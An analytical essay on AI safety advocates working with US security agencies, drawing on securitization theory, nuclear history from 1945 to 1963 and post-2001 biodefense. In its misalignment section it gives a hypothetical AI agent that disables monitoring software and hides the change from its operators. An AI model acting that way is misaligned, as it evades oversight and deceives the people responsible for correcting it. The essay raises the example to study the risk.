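# AI safety advocates and the national security community: access to state power and the risks of security framing

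## The two communities and the idea of securitization

AI safety advocates are people and organizations whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some work inside the companies that build the systems, others in nonprofit groups, universities or government offices. The national security community consists of the defense, intelligence, homeland security and nuclear weapons agencies, the committees that oversee them, and the think tanks and contractors that work with them. During the 2020s, mostly in the United States, people from the two groups have worked together on export controls for AI chips, tests of whether AI models help anyone build weapons, cyber threats, and protecting AI companies from spies. The partnership gives advocates access to state power. Critics, including some safety advocates, say that it contributes to an arms race, draws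 attention away from the dangers that advocates set out to prevent, turns defensive work to offensive use and makes cooperation with China harder.

The two groups agree most easily about dangers that involve an adversary. One is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. If Chinese hackers might copy an American company's weights, an intelligence officer worries about losing an advantage. A safety advocate worries that the people who get a powerful system may strip out its safeguards, and that the field will have one more leading competitor. Both want better security. Officials are also familiar with misuse, meaning harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, because they worried about terrorists with pathogens and foreign hackers in the power grid long before chatbots existed. The groups agree only partly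 on China. China hawks, who put winning the contest with China first among foreign policy aims, want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese data centers, and so do many safety advocates. But some advocates value an American lead only because it might allow more time for caution, and others regard the contest itself as the main danger.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its computing bill. The agent switches off the monitoring software because monitoring costs money, and hides the change because its operators would reverse it. Nobody attacked the company, so a threat analyst who starts from an adversary's intentions would have none to examine. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system, and this was the first fear of many advocates. Misalignment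 also needs different remedies from misuse. Screening customers and blocking questions about pathogens will stop some misusers, but neither step repairs a fault in the system's own aims.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Calling AI a national security matter can be a step in what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998) calls securitization. In this process, someone presents an issue as a threat to survival, and an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. These scholars and their circle, known as the Copenhagen School, kept the traditional link between security and survival but applied it well beyond the military. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

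Securitization begins when someone with standing calls a development a security matter. Ole Wæver's chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* compares the word "security" to a bet or a promise, because saying it performs the act. When a state representative applies the word to a development, the state claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. AI safety advocates can raise the alarm, but on Wæver's account the state and its elites have the final say over what that right covers, and power holders can use it to take control of an issue or to serve themselves. An advocate who persuades an official to call AI a security matter therefore also hands over the decision about how the state responds.

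The speaker has to name a threat and the thing whose survival it endangers, which theorists call the referent object. Rita Floyd explains in *Security and the Environment* that the speech is only a "securitising move" until a designated audience accepts it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was a securitising move with humanity as the referent object. Signatures from scientists could not complete it, because the audience that has to accept it is the one that can authorize action. For most of the policies in dispute, that means Congress, the president and the agencies.

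Once the audience accepts that an issue is a security threat, the issue leaves ordinary bargaining and exceptional measures become possible. Martin (2022) notes in *Climate Change and Global Security* that those who object to a security framing of climate change fear wider executive power, secrecy, suspended individual rights and state violence. Much AI policy does not need exceptional measures. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report their training and test results, a duty like those that drug makers and the aviation industry routinely meet. But they think a regime in which a government registers, monitors and controls every system above some level of capability would probably require securitization first.

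Securitization does not require anyone to check whether the danger exists. In a passage that Floyd quotes, Buzan and colleagues decline "to peek behind this to decide whether it is really a threat". A government can mobilize against a danger that does not exist, and it can ignore a real one because nobody with standing spoke up or because the audience was not persuaded. So when Congress treats AI as a matter of survival, or when advocates fail to win support, that is evidence about persuasion and not about how dangerous AI is.

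Stritzel (2007) judged that work on securitization had only begun to turn the idea into a full theory of security. Floyd's criticism is more relevant here because it concerns motives. She counts a securitization as complete only when the relevant agent changes its behavior and cites the threat as justification, and then she asks who benefits. In her study of US environmental policy, the Clinton administrations declared that environmental problems threatened the American people, but did not act accordingly, and she concludes that the beneficiary was the administration itself. A threat can give an agency a reason to exist or help it keep its budget while the people it claims to protect gain little. Floyd also rejects the Copenhagen School's view that securitization is almost always wrong, and would allow it where human beings at large benefit. Even Buzan and colleagues granted that it has "tactical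 attractions", such as drawing attention to environmental problems, and safety advocates who go to security officials feel the same attraction.

How the danger is described depends partly on which officials safety advocates approach. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts by government bodies, experts and news outlets, and separated threat language, which names an adversary and calls for urgent and exceptional action, from risk language, which looks for underlying causes of harm and proposes regulation. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, they counted 696 references to China. Passages on militarization made up 10.67% of the coded material in that report, and passages on regulation 3.34%. For Biden's order the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The sample is small, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose the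 texts, and word counts do not measure policy directly. Still, the contrast matters for misalignment, because a system that fails with no enemy behind it fits easily into risk language and badly into threat language.

### Humanity as the thing to protect

The extinction statement of 2023 asked governments to protect everyone. Theorists call this macrosecuritization, meaning securitization with humanity rather than one nation as the referent object. Nathan Sears, a political scientist, wrote his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto on why great powers so rarely carry it out. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, he argued that a story about humanity competes with a story about the nation inside each government. The major powers have some room to agree when the story about humanity dominates, but when the national story does, rivalry pushes each power to put its own strength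 and security ahead of the survival of all. Sears took this to be the main reason past attempts failed. Buzan and Wæver had suggested in 2009 that the nation tends to win because a state has a clearly defined opponent, and its members know who they are partly by contrast with that opponent, while humanity has no opponent.

The record so far supports Sears. According to *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the atomic bomb as a warning that states can adopt a dangerous technology and then be unable to give it up. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds that rival great powers have shaped the language of national security, which provides reasons for deterrence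 and hides the alternative. However, two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the standard for success here is demanding. Biological weapons also point the other way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states first gave up their biological weapons programs on national security grounds, and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the result was a lower risk of biological attack for everybody.

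From this they draw a more hopeful view than Sears's. A government that makes AI developers build in safeguards against help with bioweapons, or makes companies guard their weights against China, acts in its own interest but also protects other countries. In such cases, national framing can be a stepping stone to wider protection. It becomes dangerous when the aim is to beat a rival to the most powerful systems, since that encourages larger spending, less caution and, at the extreme, a strike on the rival's data centers. I do not think we can tell from the biological case whether AI will follow the protective path or the competitive one.

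A state that gives up germ weapons loses little if it can deter attack by other means, but AI could bring wealth and military strength that governments will not readily give up. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 essay, accordingly uses Sears's thesis to argue against "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead in AI.

### The security dilemma

The Copenhagen School expected securitization to produce security dilemmas. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither side wants a conflict. If one government builds guarded data centers to defend its networks, its rival cannot easily tell whether the data centers will also be used to plan attacks, so it builds its own.

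An example with invented numbers shows how talk alone can do damage. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI programs or race. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other faces the same choices.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, worth 4 to each. The worst, worth 0, is to hold back while the rival races. Racing is worth 3 if the rival restrains and 2 if it races. Let p be the probability, in one state's judgment, that the rival will restrain. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4p and racing 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice only if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.8, the state expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. If its officials then spend a year hearing that the rival is bent on dominance, and p falls to 0.5, restraint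 is worth 2.0 and racing 2.5. The state races, although nothing about the rival or the technology has changed. The rival sees this, lowers its own estimate, and makes the same calculation.

A China hawk would object to the payoffs. If winning the race alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing yields 3p + 2, which exceeds 4p at every possible level of trust, so reassuring talk doesn't help. Much of the disagreement between hawks and their critics is about this payoff. They also dispute the payoff of 0 for lone restraint. If inspections or strong defenses raised it to 1, the required trust would drop from 2/3 to 1/2, which is one reason to want some security measures even on the critics' view.

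### The argument for partnering

The case for working with security officials rests on three premises. The strongest is that only states can do some of what advocates want. A company can secure its own facilities and withhold its own model, but it cannot stop a chip shipment to a competitor abroad, prosecute or retaliate against thieves, or reach an agreement with Beijing. Advocates who want any of these need the government officials who handle export controls, espionage and rival powers.

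The next premise is that security officials act fast and with support from both parties. Securitization theory would predict the speed, since the point of leaving normal politics is to skip its delays. But those delays include hearings, public comment and courts, which advocates may want when an agency does something they dislike. Bipartisan support is less certain. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found threat language mostly in documents from the first Trump administration and risk language more often under Biden, though they call the finding inconclusive. If it holds, both parties may agree that AI is a security issue but mean different things by it.

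The most doubtful premise is that officials who work on threats they share with safety advocates will go on to address threats they do not share. In its favor, officials who test models for help with bioweapons acquire laboratories, staff and contacts in the companies, which they could later use to test for misalignment. Loss of control would also harm each state directly, and governments share an interest in keeping their monopoly on force. But advocates need officials to move from the threat of an enemy using AI to the threat of an AI system that is dangerous without an enemy behind it. The Biological Weapons Convention gives no example of such a shift, because the threat stayed the same while more states became involved.

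Anyone can use the security frame. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies used it in their comments on the federal government's AI Action Plan. Amazon, for instance, wrote that national security was best served by "policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". Once leadership in AI counts as a condition of national survival, every rule that slows an American company seems to help the enemy. Advocates who strengthen the frame to win chip controls may find others using it against safety rules a year later.

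Defenders of the partnership between AI safety advocates and the national security community argue that security agencies will take up AI whatever advocates do, because of its military and economic value. On this view, advocates can only choose between taking part in the discussions and leaving them to others. If that is right, advocates can be blamed for what they add to securitization, but not for securitization itself.

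### Five claims that evidence can test

The dispute turns on five claims, the first from supporters of the partnership and the others from its critics.

1. Access brings real power. The test is whether officials adopted a measure that advocates sought and would not have adopted without them. Invitations, briefings and a paragraph in a strategy document are weak evidence.
2. Misalignment is sidelined. Staff, money and test programs would have to go to misuse and foreign rivals at the expense of work on misaligned systems. The comparison is awkward, because without the partnership governments might have paid for no such work at all.
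3. The race speeds up. Spending or haste would have to rise because of security talk, beyond what commercial rivalry already explains.
4. Defensive work is turned to offense. One would look for the same people, data or tools in a program of attack. Secrecy makes this the hardest claim to check, and silence from the agencies is poor proof that nothing happened.
5. Cooperation with rivals becomes harder. Here the evidence would be talks that a government refused, cut short or emptied of content because of measures the partnership had promoted. Talks that went ahead in spite of those measures would count against the claim.

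## The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1963

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning helped start the American program, which the Army took over in 1942 as the Manhattan Project. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without a bomb, but the project continued, and some of the scientists who had raised the alarm had little say over what the Army would do with the weapon. From then until 1963 they tried to influence its use and control, sometimes as lobbyists and sometimes as official advisers.

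### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago wrote a secret report to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, opposing an unannounced atomic attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for at most a few years, because foreign physicists knew the basic science and the Soviet Union would almost certainly find uranium on its own territory. It also argued that only an international agreement, not a larger stockpile, could protect American cities from a surprise attack, and that the United States would struggle to convince other countries it wanted to abolish the bomb after using it without warning. The scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

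They also made an argument based purely on national advantage, for officials who thought a treaty was hopeless. A race would begin as soon as the world knew that the bomb worked, so the United States should postpone that moment and use the time to lengthen its lead. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, which was a good forecast, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

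The Chicago scientists worked for the government but had no seat on the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use. Four senior physicists advised the committee as its Scientific Panel, but even they got their way only where they agreed with what officials already planned. Five days after the date on the Chicago report, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also recommended that, before using the bomb, Washington tell the Soviet Union, France and China about its progress and invite suggestions for cooperation. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, the Interim Committee agreed with the panel in rejecting a demonstration. It did not adopt the panel's advice on the Soviet Union, concluding only that President Harry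 Truman should mention a new kind of weapon at the Potsdam conference.

Szilard, one of the seven, then tried to reach Truman directly. His *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed with him. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes what happened to the petition. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that it go through official channels. Military authorities stopped its circulation at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, saying that it revealed the existence of a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director and a member of the Scientific Panel, talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. Groves sent the petition on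 only in August, an assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

Groves looked for grounds to act against Szilard. In a letter of July 4, 1945, transcribed in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (Dannen 1995), he asked Winston Churchill's science adviser what Szilard had told the adviser two years earlier. The adviser replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". After Japan's surrender, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, wrote to remind Szilard that the Espionage Act still applied. Junior signers of Szilard's petition had less protection than a famous physicist. Two government lists in the same file as the petition sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often record when their employment ended. Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The Nuclear Museum reports that few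 signers went on working on weapons. Many could not get a clearance, but others stayed away for moral reasons, so it is hard to tell how many the government pushed out.

### Civilian control and its price

After the war, the scientists could speak to an audience that the Army did not control. The War Department had drafted the May–Johnson bill, under which a commission of civilians and military officers would run all atomic energy work. The bill carried penalties of up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*). Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the four members of the Scientific Panel, thought the bill acceptable, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. Many researchers in Chicago and Oak Ridge disagreed, and in November 1945 scientists from the project founded the Federation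 of Atomic Scientists, which became the Federation of American Scientists a year later. It had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to the federation's *Our History*.

The federation worked outside government, and its influence came from the desire of the public and Congress to hear from the people who had built the bomb. Chicago scientists recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to attack the bill. They also found Brien McMahon, a first-term senator looking for an issue of his own, who introduced a substitute bill in December for a civilian commission with much less secrecy. Truman withdrew his support for the Army's version.

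The Army relied mainly on secrecy in this fight. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked the Army to declassify it for use in the campaign. Wellerstein (2012) found in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that the censors demanded eight changes and that some of the cuts had no technical justification. They removed the warning that a surprise attack could destroy the chances of an international agreement, and a sentence, which Wellerstein later deciphered with one word uncertain, expressing fear that other nations would "regard us as a nascent Germany".

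*Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein 2013) recounts how Groves leaked the story of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press in February 1946. Groves was not much worried about the ring, since he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important, but the news wrecked the campaign against secrecy. By April senators had added a military liaison committee and a strict new category of secret information called "restricted data". The House then added FBI investigations for everyone with access to it, and death or life imprisonment for the most serious offenses. These provisions stayed in the Atomic Energy Act that Truman signed on August 1.

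Even so, the scientists won civilian control, their main demand. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that a civilian commission took charge of both weapons and peaceful research, and that it kept custody of almost the entire stockpile under Truman. The military took custody of most weapons from the Eisenhower years onward. The president had been backing another bill when advocates sought civilian control, so their success is good evidence that they changed the outcome, although some legislators had objections of their own. In return, anyone who wanted to advise the government on atomic weapons now needed an FBI investigation and the commission's approval. The secrecy rules also shut out Britain, a wartime partner, and contributed to its decision to build its own bomb.

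### The Baruch Plan

Scientists worked inside the government on international control. In early 1946 a group of advisers under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, prepared a report for Dean Acheson's committee at the State Department, and Oppenheimer supplied the technical advice. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed a United Nations authority that would control the world's uranium and inspect any plant that used it in quantity. Under the plan, countries could have nuclear power but not nuclear weapons. Wellerstein stresses that the plan relied on physical control of materials instead of secrecy. Truman and his Secretary of State did not much like it, but after it leaked, the State Department published it, and people took it for American policy.

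Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present it to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He wanted penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, and he wanted the United States to keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had proved that it was not building any. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet side, proposed that the United States disarm first and that each country police itself. Each government was asking the other to hold back alone, the worst outcome for the side holding back in the payoff table above. In July the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of the world's press, and by September Baruch had told Truman that he saw no prospect of agreement.

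Oppenheimer thought Baruch's changes had sunk the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as cited in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), similarly argue that the Soviet Union refused because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Wellerstein is more sympathetic to Baruch, because later arms control efforts ran into the same questions about inspections and violations. Joseph Stalin was secretly building a bomb throughout the talks, and real inspections would have forced him to open up Soviet society. I would guess that the original plan would have failed too, and that Baruch's version made it easier for Stalin to refuse.

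### The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

The 1946 Act gave scientists a permanent place in government through the General Advisory Committee, whose nine members, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission. After the Soviet test of 1949, the commission asked the committee about a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, which then had no workable design and no obvious limit to its power. All eight members who met that October opposed the program. They doubted the design would work and thought it would take reactor capacity away from making plutonium. Six of them added that the weapon "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to ask other countries to join a pledge not to proceed, since American instruments would probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

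On January 31, 1950, Truman decided to proceed with the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of the General Advisory Committee. The military chiefs wanted the weapon, and so did McMahon, the scientists' ally of 1946, who by then chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build one, heard that they could, and ended the meeting within minutes. The advisory committee's members could only advise, and their report stayed classified until 1974, so they could not take their case to the public as the federation had done. When the physicist Hans Bethe wrote about the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American* that spring, the Atomic Energy Commission had 3,000 copies of the magazine burned.

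It is far from certain that their advice would have prevented a race. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in late 1952, just after McMahon's death, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history. The Soviet Union followed with a less powerful design in August 1953.

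In November 1953 William Borden, formerly McMahon's staff director on the joint committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its general manager, Nichols, who had warned Szilard in 1945, signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Communist associations that the Army had known about when Groves cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in the spring of 1954, the government's lawyer had FBI reports on Oppenheimer's conversations with his attorneys, who were denied much of the classified evidence. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June the commissioners upheld the decision four to one.

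The commissioners who revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance cited his character and associations, and said that his views on the hydrogen bomb had played no part. Whatever their motive, the decision ended his career as a government adviser. His influence on nuclear policy had depended on his clearance, a vulnerability that critics outside government did not share. In 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

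### The test ban

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower brought a Science Advisory Committee into the White House. Until then he had heard about nuclear testing mainly from opponents of a ban, such as Teller and the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss. The new advisers told him that a ban would help the United States, because the country was ahead, and that instruments could monitor compliance. In the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed on the design of a worldwide detection network.

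New data showed that instruments would have more trouble telling small underground blasts from earthquakes than the experts had assumed, and Teller's side argued that a cheater could muffle a blast in a large cavern. By early 1963 the dispute was over the number of inspections, with Washington asking for seven a year and Moscow offering no more than three. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963. It left out underground tests and banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

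The advisers' influence came from their judgment of what a government could verify, but they had help from outside. The chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures against nuclear testing and gave them to the United Nations in 1958. He had no security clearance to lose, but the State Department had refused him a passport in 1952, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had helped with the petition, which he refused to give. Parents were also frightened because fallout, the radioactive dust from tests, had turned up in milk.

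Fallout was an unusual security problem because it could harm people without an enemy attack. American tests contaminated American children, and governments eventually acted on that. Of the dangers in this history, fallout most resembles misalignment, but the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty required little sacrifice from the nuclear powers that signed it. They moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing.

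### What writers on AI take from the bomb

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, a 2021 study of the Baruch Plan, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when powerful people seriously discussed giving up a monopoly on the bomb. They conclude that a shock can make radical proposals respectable for a time, and that excessive secrecy harmed both the government's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needed. They acknowledge that one case is a weak basis for general rules.

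Soviet agents infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its security, and Toby Ord (2022) infers that an AI project guarded as closely as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas at a similar rate. Rivals would then stay close behind, and the leading developer could not count on a long pause for safety work. Ord therefore rejects plans to leave that work until powerful AI is near. His case looks stronger if companies guard their secrets less well than the Army did. But the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and separation plants after it had the ideas, and a rival short of advanced chips might face a similar delay. That delay would not protect against a rival that stole finished model weights, since running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

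Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead. In their account, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other. An advocate who supports an American lead in AI as a route to a later agreement with China has to explain why China would sign while it was behind.

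Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics who say the technologies are too different. In her view, people can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, avoid approaches that failed, and imagine ambitious proposals, and none of these uses requires a close match. Her defense is partly convincing, but she selected works that explicitly draw lessons from the nuclear domain, so her sample leans toward people who already found the comparison useful.

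### Where the parallel breaks down

In 1945 the state owned the bomb, the plants and the secrets. A scientist who disagreed with Groves could not publish the disputed facts or take the work to another employer. Private companies now build the leading AI models, and their researchers can resign, found a competitor or talk to reporters within the limits of their contracts. An AI company can also refuse to sell to the government, which nobody at Los Alamos could do. But commercial rivalry would drive an AI race even if every defense official lost interest. The scientists' victory of 1946 left the government owning all production of fissionable material. The equivalent for AI would be nationalizing the leading companies, which goes further than many modern calls for a "Manhattan Project".

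The bomb was also one kind of weapon, made from a rare metal. Inspectors can account for uranium, and a government can permit reactors while forbidding bombs. That line is much harder to draw for a general technology, since the same model may both repair software and break into networks. Hatz cites the proposal of Sastry and colleagues (2024) to control AI chips the way uranium is controlled. They concede that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of copyable model weights. Several of the works Hatz reviews add that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger.

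The larger difference for misalignment is that a bomb has no aims of its own. Apart from accidents and fallout, every danger the atomic scientists described involved a government that might use the weapon, so their experience is little evidence of whether security officials can learn to fear the technology itself.

In 2026, with money from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, the Federation of American Scientists published *Converging Risks*, which adopts the familiar security formula that risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. If "threat" means only a hostile person or state, the formula, taken literally, gives a misaligned AI system a risk of zero, however large the other two factors are. The federation therefore counts the AI system itself as a possible threat. It warns that weak oversight could lead to a loss of control, after which the system would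 be the source of danger.

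## The expansion of US biodefense after 2001

A week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone mailed powdered anthrax spores from a street mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, to news organizations. In early October, the sender mailed a second batch to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The notes inside were written to look as if they came from Islamist terrorists. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) counts at least 22 people who developed anthrax, five of whom died. Two of the dead worked at the same mail center in Washington. About 10,000 other people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a contaminated mail center in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005.

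The atomic scientists had warned of a weapon that nobody had yet used, whereas the anthrax letters of 2001 showed that a biological attack was possible. Congress then funded a large biodefense program to detect, prevent and treat deliberate outbreaks of disease. Because this work requires people who can grow pathogens, the program increased the number of laboratories and people handling dangerous ones.

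### Money, laboratories and people

Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons specialist, wrote *Biological Threat Assessment* in 2004, when the Bush administration was requesting about $7.6 billion for civilian biodefense, up from $414 million in 2001. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, used a wider count that includes the Pentagon and found that funding rose from $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2001 to almost $5 billion a year later. Less than 2% of the money went to preventing other countries and groups from getting biological weapons.

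These totals are a poor guide to how much dangerous work the government paid for. Sell and Watson (2013) found that 88% of the $6.69 billion proposed for fiscal year 2014 would go to programs that served other purposes, such as public health, as well as biodefense.

Laboratory counts are more informative. US laboratories work at four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for agents such as anthrax that can cause lethal infections when inhaled, and level 4 is for Ebola and similar viruses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, traced the growth in these laboratories mainly to the biodefense research that followed the 2001 anthrax letters. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) gives the following figures for institutions registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

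| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People approved for access | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| CDC inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| CDC oversight budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

The number of laboratories per inspector thus rose from about 17 to about 49. The comparison has no baseline from before the letters, because full registration became compulsory only in November 2003, and some of the early growth may be existing laboratories registering. GAO noted in 2013 that the expansion had begun in the 1990s and sped up after the attack. Laboratories that held none of the listed pathogens did not have to register. When GAO asked 12 federal agencies how many level 3 and level 4 laboratories the country had, none knew. No agency was responsible for looking for insider threats either.

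### The Army scientist

Investigators first suspected Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, and later cleared him. By 2007 the FBI had traced the spores to a flask labeled RMR-1029 at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher, had created and kept the flask. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he killed himself in July 2008, so the case never went to trial. The Department of Justice relied on his access and skill, and on the late nights he had spent alone in the laboratory just before each mailing. As a motive, it cited his vaccine program, which was failing in the summer of 2001 and was "suddenly rejuvenated" after the letters.

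At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Academies then reviewed the laboratory evidence. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture and the FBI had not examined that possibility rigorously. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the mailer needed or how long the spores took to prepare, which might have been two or three days or several months. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt and did not review the rest of the investigation. In its reply, the FBI praised the committee for confirming the value of microbial forensics.

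The evidence that the anthrax came from a laboratory is much stronger than the evidence against Ivins. All the letters carried the Ames strain. Scientists isolated it from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and shipped it to the Army institute, and other research laboratories later obtained it. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the strain. The spores probably descended from a stock that the government kept for defensive research, although Americans had taken the letters as proof of what foreign terrorists could do.

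Four years before the FBI named Ivins, Tucker argued that trusted insiders were more likely to leak a pathogen than terrorists were to break in and steal one. He thought background checks would reduce the danger but not remove it, since spies had passed the checks at the CIA and the FBI. The government nevertheless responded to the anthrax letters by approving thousands of people to work with such agents. The total risk did not necessarily rise, because rules introduced after 2001 required an FBI check for everyone with access, which may have made each person less dangerous as the number grew. GAO found that no agency was responsible for assessing the total risk.

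### Making a pathogen in order to study it

Threat characterization is biodefense research that involves producing or modifying an agent, or building part of a weapon, to find out how dangerous it would be. Supporters usually argue that an enemy may already have such a weapon, and that a vaccine that has not been tested against the modified agent may fail. Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, called the work a critical part of national biodefense but thought it would need strict procedures to keep it legal.

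The legal problem comes from Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or peaceful justification. Whether a culture is lawful therefore depends largely on why someone holds it. According to some lawyers, the ban on munitions and other means of delivering germs for hostile purposes has no such exception. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (Enemark 2006) describes a wide gray area between forbidden offense and permitted defense.

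On September 4, 2001, two weeks before the first anthrax letters, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects on biological weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it. A CIA contractor rebuilt and tested a Soviet-designed bomblet for spreading germs. A third team built a mock germ factory from equipment that anyone could buy. The government said all three projects were defensive, but some international lawyers thought the bomblet violated the Biological Weapons Convention whatever its purpose. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that parties to the convention make to reassure one another. Tucker remarks that it would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation for doing the same.

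The projects began before the letters, but the expansion gave this kind of research a permanent facility. In 2004 the new Department of Homeland Security described plans for a center at Fort Detrick that would acquire, grow, modify and disperse pathogens, including genetically engineered ones. Okutani (2007) reports in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* that officials at first intended to classify all of the center's work. The department designed the building so that every room could hold secret research, and it expected more than 95% of the staff to need top-level clearances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007). Senior department officials, some of whom oversaw the research, reviewed each project for treaty compliance before it started. If they disagreed, the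 secretary decided. Critics wanted other agencies or the White House to take part in the reviews.

An official at the center said it would not make germs more harmful just to see what happened, and would consider such work only after it had validated information that someone else had already done so. Tucker doubted that this would reassure foreign governments, and warned of a "biological security dilemma". He also pointed out that terrorists' known efforts were crude, and that analysts who try to predict an enemy's inventions tend to imagine what they would build themselves.

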